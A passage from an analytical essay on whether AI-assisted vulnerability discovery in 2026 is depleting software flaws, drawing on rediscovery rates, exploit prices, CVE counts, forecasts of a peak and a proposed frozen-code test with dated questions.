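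The two studies differ partly because they measured different things. RAND measured how often secretly held flaws became public. Herr and colleagues measured how often newly reported flaws were reported again, which usually happened within weeks. About two thirds of Chrome's rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, which could happen if many people were using the same new tool or examining the same new feature. RAND's collection was also small and possibly unusual, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out. People who keep exploits for years may prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find.

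Neither study measures how often a rival finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret, which is what an intelligence agency most needs to know. Vendors' records miss these secret finds and some public ones. OpenSSL credited only one of the two parties that found Heartbleed, so its 3.5% rediscovery rate is probably too low. Rediscovery rates also vary with severity. In figures that Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues, people rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe bugs, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two tiers.

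A rediscovery rate can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities a product has, though the estimate has all the weaknesses of capture-recapture. If the public finds 5.7% of a secret collection of vulnerabilities in a year, it presumably finds about 5.7% of similar flaws outside the collection. A product with 100 public finds a year would then have about 1,750 vulnerabilities. At 12.7%, the rate from another respectable study, it would have about 790. The two estimates differ by more than a factor of two, even before accounting for how hard the flaws are to find.

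AI is probably raising the rate at which separate searchers find the same flaw, but how much depends on who uses which model. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, a model that searched again usually found the same flaw, but only 17% of the potential issues in Echo's test came from more than one model. An attacker who runs the defender's model on the same code should therefore find many of the same flaws within days, while an attacker with a different model may find mostly different ones.

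This threatens the usual practice of keeping a reported flaw secret for 90 days. As Lbath and colleagues point out, the practice assumes that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw before it is fixed. The PHP flaw in the previous section, which three parties reported within six weeks, shows that the assumption can fail, but one case can't establish a new rate of rediscovery.

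A collision also doesn't show that PHP is running out of flaws. Three parties might find the same flaw because few remain, or because they all used similar tools on the same part of the code. Knowing which tools they used could help distinguish these explanations, since a collision between different methods is better evidence that few flaws remain.

### What the price of an exploit reveals

If vulnerabilities were running out, each would take more work to find, and exploits should become more expensive. Prices also reflect what buyers and sellers believe, including those who never publish their finds.

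Exploit prices also depend on things other than how many vulnerabilities remain. *To Burn or Not to Burn* (Geer and Callas, 2017) quotes RAND's view that most of a zero-day exploit's price comes from its value and the lack of supply, not from the labour of making it. A government that suddenly wants to read messages on a particular phone can push up the price of an exploit for it even if the phone's software hasn't changed. RAND also thought that a serious attacker "can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target", so a high price for one product doesn't mean that attackers have few ways in.

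Defences can raise the price of exploits even as the number of vulnerabilities grows. Microsoft's protections raised prices by making each memory error harder to exploit, while the number of memory errors the company recorded rose.

Bug bounties are a more visible market, but their totals are easy to misread because they depend on the number of bugs as well as the price of each. Sprague reports that researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year earlier, and interprets this as rising demand for human ingenuity. But if the number of paid reports rose by 50% while total payments rose by 25%, the average payment would have fallen by about 17%. Sprague also says that easy findings now pay less, as one would expect if AI had made them plentiful.

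The cost of producing an exploit is easier to interpret than its selling price. OpenAI's October search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,280 in computing for each working exploit. If similar exploits kept selling for far more than that, the likely explanation would be that few people could use the model, not that the kernel had few flaws. As access spread, the price would fall towards the cost of the search, even with no new vulnerabilities in the code.

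## Forecasts of the surge, and the observations that would decide between them

If the vulnerabilities in existing software were running out, people would eventually report fewer of them, but in 2026 they reported far more. Lbath and colleagues found that monthly CVE records rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, and that the total for those ten months was more than double that of 2025. Every class of vulnerability contributed to the rise.

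The share of new finds rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. In the code that Lbath and colleagues could date, severe bugs at least ten years old surfaced 6 to 11 times as often in those months as in 2025. Most of that increase reflected the overall rise in records, but old bugs' share of the dated records also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. If few vulnerabilities remained, searches would not keep finding more old, severe bugs, so these figures show no sign of exhaustion yet.

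Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset drawn from the same CVE list with slightly different totals, extends the record to early December:

| Month of 2026 | CVE records | Change from the month before | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 7,815 | +15% | 4,125 |
| July | 9,756 | +25% | 5,421 |
| August | 12,252 | +26% | 7,045 |
| September | 14,922 | +22% | 7,748 |
| October | 17,001 | +14% | 8,492 |
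| November | 17,223 | +1% | 7,995 |

Growth almost stopped in November, and the number of severe records fell 6%. Part of that fall may disappear, because records without a severity score rose from 866 to 1,493. One month is also weak evidence in a series this uneven, since the count fell 29% in November 2025 and then rose 81% in December.

A flat count could also mean that the people who check, fix and publish findings have reached their limit. As of early November, Anthropic alone had about 28,000 candidate vulnerabilities that no outside firm had reviewed. If publishing is the bottleneck, the count can level off while the number of unpublished flaws keeps growing.

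### What else raised the count

Some of the rise would have happened without AI. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth had already sped up in October 2022. In Epoch AI's data, the number of records grew by 20% from 2024 to 2025. Another 20% increase would have added about 8,000 records to the first ten months of 2026, but the actual increase was about 50,000.

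Many more people were also searching. Lbath and colleagues found 10,326 distinct finders credited in 2026, up from 3,987 in 2025. People with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits, although newcomers' share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. The number of finders grew 2.6-fold but the records crediting them only 2.1-fold, so records per finder fell by about a fifth. This could mean that easy flaws are getting scarcer, or that thousands of newcomers each reported one or two flaws with an AI tool. If those newcomers lose interest, reports will fall while the flaws stay in the code.

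At GitHub, which handles reports for many open-source projects, the rise was spread across many reporters and projects. VulnCheck quotes GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli, who put the largest reporter at about 3% of the volume and the largest project at about 7%.

Changes in how organisations issue records are harder to separate from changes in discovery. The Linux project began issuing its own records in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, it then assigned them to thousands of fixes that developers had copied to older kernels, which raised the totals for 2024 and 2025 without any change in the code. In 2026, the number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year since 2019. The number from third parties grew 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that owners gain most from AI searches of their code.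 But vendors would cause the same jump if they started publishing flaws they used to fix quietly.

Headlines about a single company can also mislead when the total includes other companies' vulnerabilities. Microsoft's June 2026 update covered 571 CVE records, but only 208 were Microsoft's own, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026).

The records rarely identify the tool. In 2025, 268 credited an AI system, compared with 2,290 by the end of October 2026, and the share rose from under 1% to about 2.5%. It then stayed between 2.4 and 2.8% in every quarter, even as the total multiplied. If AI caused most of the growth and finders credited their tools consistently, the share should have kept climbing. Either finders stopped mentioning AI as it became routine, or other causes contributed substantially.

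### Forecasts of a peak

On 5 August 2026 Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, posted a conceptual graph of the surge that was not fitted to data. Lbath and colleagues cite the graph and the news site LWN's October report on the Linux kernel maintainers' summit for the view that the surge will end once AI has swept existing code. Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, also expected a peak, but wrote on 22 October that matters would get "a lot worse before they get better". Phil Venables, former security chief at Google Cloud, wrote in October about a surge that maintainers may be unable to absorb.

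Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET argued on WeLiveSecurity in August that no amount of human effort could search the software of the past thirty years for flaws, but that AI might get through all of it. Developers would meanwhile run the same tools on new code before releasing it. Anscombe conceded that better models would still find more flaws in the old software, and that hoping for calm after the surge might be "misplaced optimism".

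In August, Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, called the kernel's oversized test versions a "new normal" and attributed them to reviews by AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. By November, he thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). That week's test version was also large, but partly because it included code that he had been too busy to add to the previous one.

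BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it, gives the hopeful view some support. AI-written fixes there outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. Where fixes outpace reports, the backlog of known bugs should shrink, but the comparison doesn't measure how many bugs remain unreported.

Records that credit an AI system grew 8.8-fold a year, or about 20% a month, from July 2025 to September 2026. In a scenario from Lbath and colleagues, that growth slows to a peak and the count then falls with a half-life of 10 to 24 months. If the monthly total of all records had peaked in November 2026 and declined at those rates, it would be between about 7,500 and 12,200 a year later. Even the lower figure is well above the roughly 4,000 a month that was normal in 2025.

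The scenario can't confirm that a peak is coming, because Lbath and colleagues placed the peak where Adkins, Clinton and the summit report had put it. They based the decline on what happened after people introduced fuzzing and security audits, but those precedents differ greatly in speed. Finds in OSS-Fuzz dropped steeply within about a month, while the rate of reports in OpenBSD's old code took seven and a half years to halve. In both cases the later searchers mostly used the same methods as the earlier ones, whereas AI models have been changing every few months.

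Purely statistical forecasts don't require guessing at a peak, but they go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) expected about 66,000 records for the year. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that volume was then more than 46% above FIRST's original forecast, and that FIRST's team attributed the increase to both AI and changes in reporting. The new forecast was close to the total the year would have reached at the average pace of January to May. Epoch AI's count passed that forecast in September and reached 106,057 by the end of November.

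CVEForecast, a site run by RogoLabs, uses machine learning to predict how many records will appear. Lbath and colleagues plotted its 7 November forecast beside their own scenario. Such a model can follow a trend in past counts, but those counts contain no information about how many flaws remain or when a better search method will arrive.

### Reasons to expect no lasting decline

Gaynor and Stenberg offer no dates, but both doubt that repairing bugs one by one will end the supply. Gaynor also warns against assuming that people will keep finding vulnerabilities at the same rate, a habit that affects every forecast. When fuzzers began to keep inputs that reached new code, people suddenly found vulnerabilities in almost any program that parsed files or messages. Likewise, a quiet year after a surge would show that the current tools had found most of what they could, but the next tool might find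 far more.

The two sides could therefore agree about the number of records in 2027 and still disagree about the pool of remaining vulnerabilities. Under either view, reports will fall for a while if the current models approach their limits. The two sides disagree about what a better model would then find in the same code and whether developers will catch new flaws before release.

In the best-known cases from 2026, later AI searches found far more bugs in the Linux kernel but fewer in Firefox. Neither comparison held both the code and the budget constant.

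### Why attacks may not follow the count

The number of attacks may be a poor indicator of whether vulnerabilities are running out. The number of exploited flaws has hardly responded to the surge in recorded vulnerabilities, so it may not respond much to a decline either.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. New CVE records rose by 45% over the same period. The ratio of exploited flaws to new records was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. The ratio fell because the number of new records grew faster than the number of exploited flaws.

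Attackers need only a small part of what searchers find, so an attacker with a few dozen working exploits would hardly be affected if the pool of vulnerabilities shrank from 10,000 to 5,000. An old exploit keeps working wherever people haven't installed the fix, and halfway through 2026, 46% of the actively exploited flaws that Cisco Talos (2026) examined dated from 2025 or earlier. Attackers also prefer software that anyone on the internet can reach. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 163 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs behind many websites. But most of the vulnerabilities that developers now fix in each Linux kernel release are low priority and often sit in old or obscure driver code, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

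Evidence of attacks also arrives late. The median gap between a CVE record and the first known exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, and the gap can be years, so most flaws published in the autumn are too recent to judge. About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly as many as in 2024 and 2025, while the number of CVE records surged. Using a 31-day window makes the comparison fairer because every flaw has the same time to be exploited.

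The catalogues of exploited flaws miss many attacks and disagree with one another. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and the US government's catalogue listed only 12 of those 61. *The Vulnpocalypse Report* (Grossman, 2026) traced 3,769 exploited flaws from January 2018 to mid-July 2026, an average of about 440 a year, which is fewer than VulnCheck now counts in six months.

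Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had discovered with AI and found evidence that 14 of them, or 1.3%, had been exploited. Since the overall ratio was 1.4%, Garrity saw no sign that AI-found flaws were more likely to be exploited. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 1.4% divides the number of exploited flaws of any age by the number of new records, while the 1.3% is the share of one group of flaws that showed evidence of exploitation. With only 14 cases, the true rate for the group could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

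### What each outcome would look like

The table lists what we would expect to see under each of the four outcomes. "Frozen code" means a version of a program that nobody changes after the first search.

| Observation | Exhaustion | Class shift | Steady inflow | Saturation until the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the flaws found | Rises while old flaws surface, then very few old ones appear, whatever the tool | Differs by class: low where new code causes the rise | Settles at a low level, since most finds are in recent code | Falls, then jumps when a better model reaches old flaws |
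| Finds on frozen code by successive models | Each model finds far fewer, down to almost none | Fall in the declining class; other classes rise only if searchers get better at finding them | Fall almost to none, while finds in current code continue | One model runs dry, and the next finds many more |
| Overlap between independent searchers | High, even between very different methods | High for the declining class, lower for the others | High, mostly in recent code | High for the same model, low for different ones |
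| Absolute counts by class | Fall in every class | Fall in one class, rise in others | Level off near the inflow of each class | Fall, then jump in the classes that the new model handles better |
| Exploited flaws | Fewer new ones; attackers rely on unpatched systems and on deceiving people | The mix changes, and the total may not | Roughly constant, with fewer old flaws among them | May rise after each new model, until fixes reach users |

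Good searching nearly empties old code of vulnerabilities under both exhaustion and steady inflow, so only the vulnerabilities found in new code distinguish the two. Distinguishing exhaustion from saturation, in which current models have found all they can but vulnerabilities remain, requires a better model.

Duplicate reports are the first of two kinds of evidence from 2026 that look more informative than they are. In May, Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" on the kernel's security list and warned people who had found a bug with AI that somebody else had probably found it too (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). The kernel developers have since changed their rules so that bugs found with AI go through the public process instead of staying secret (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). The duplicates in May probably arose because many people were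 running the same few models. Overlap would normally suggest a small pool of bugs, but in October OpenAI reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the same kernel.

Counts of a single class can also mislead. Rapid7 (2026) found that reports of missing authentication, where a system performs a sensitive action without checking who is asking, rose by 247% in a year. By Epoch AI's count, all CVE records rose by 74% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, so missing authentication became more prominent. But a class shift requires reports of at least one class to fall, and reports of every class rose in 2026.

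### A test on frozen code

Comparing what successive models find in unchanged code would best distinguish these outcomes. Researchers have come close to making this comparison. Galea Curmi and Wilde kept one program fixed but compared models of about the same generation. The team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel again after each improvement to its own system, the last of which was to train its models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Each improvement revealed many more flaws, which favours saturation over exhaustion, but the team did not set out to control the budget or the version of the code.

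For a decisive test, organisers could choose twenty programs and keep a copy of each as it stood on 1 January 2027. Some should be C programs already heavily searched for bugs, such as a browser component and part of a kernel, and others should be neglected ones. A few should be web applications whose owners have written down what each user may do, so that reviewers can confirm missing permission checks as well as memory errors.

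Every six months for two years, the organisers run the strongest available models from three companies on the frozen copies. Each model gets the same budget and no internet access, and the organisers repeat its searches until they yield almost nothing new. The models from the first round also get a fresh budget in every later round. If the first-round models find no more bugs while a newer model finds many, neither luck nor extra spending can explain the difference.

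Newer models may have been trained on reports of flaws published after the copies were frozen. The organisers therefore keep a list of every known flaw in the frozen copies, whoever found it, and count a find as new only if it isn't on the list. When a model finds a flaw that others published after its training ended, the organisers use that find to measure how much independent searchers overlap. Reviewers who don't know which model produced a report confirm each flaw with a working demonstration and rate its severity by rules fixed in advance. Maintainers receive every confirmed flaw and repair their current versions, while the frozen copies stay as they are.

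Suppose the first round finds 200 severe flaws. If the next three rounds find 60, 15 and 3, the frozen code is running out of flaws that AI can find. If they find 150, 180 and 120, each model has only reached its own limit. Exhaustion also depends on how much the remaining flaws cost to find. If a round costs $1 million, the last three flaws cost about $330,000 each, and the code is exhausted only if a flaw is worth less than that to an attacker. Human auditors and fuzzers should also get a final round with the same budget, because exhaustion has to hold for every available method.

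The same models should search the code that developers add to these programs each month. If the models stop finding flaws in the frozen copies but keep finding severe ones in new code, the number of remaining flaws has settled at a level set by how fast new code adds them, and better searching of old code won't lower it much further. The test would still miss any kind of flaw that no model, auditor or fuzzer can recognise.

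### Five questions with dates

Such a test would take two years, but public records could settle some narrower questions sooner.

1. Will Epoch AI's dataset show an average of fewer than 12,500 CVE records a month from September to November 2027? The average for the same months of 2026 was 16,382. If November 2026 was the peak, the half-lives in the scenario by Lbath and colleagues imply an average between about 8,000 and 12,500. A yes would support the forecasts of a peak but leave open whether the pool had shrunk or people had stopped searching.

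2. From July to October 2027, will severe Linux kernel bugs at least ten years old appear in CVE records less than half as often per month as in July to October 2026? Anyone can repeat the method of Lbath and colleagues on the public list by the end of 2027. A yes would be the first sign that old kernel code was running low, provided that new models had searched it in the meantime.

3. By 31 December 2027, will Mozilla or an AI company report that a single model found more than 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in code that was already in Firefox 150? Mozilla released that version in April 2026 after its own large AI search, and its version history shows how old each faulty line is. A yes would be strong evidence that new models keep reopening old code. A no would be weaker evidence of depletion, because nobody may have searched hard enough.

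4. In the CVE list for 2027, will records of memory errors fall by at least 20% from 2026 while records of missing authentication and missing permission checks rise by at least 20%? Anyone can check by the end of January 2028. A yes would be the first clear class shift in the totals, though the rise might only mean that AI had become better at finding such flaws. The frozen copies could show which.

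5. Will VulnCheck count more than 750 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2027? That would be about 50% more than the 495 of a year earlier, and VulnCheck's half-yearly report should settle it by the end of August 2027. A yes would suggest that attackers had begun to use the flood of new flaws. A no would reveal little about the size of the pool, since attackers have plenty of old flaws to use.
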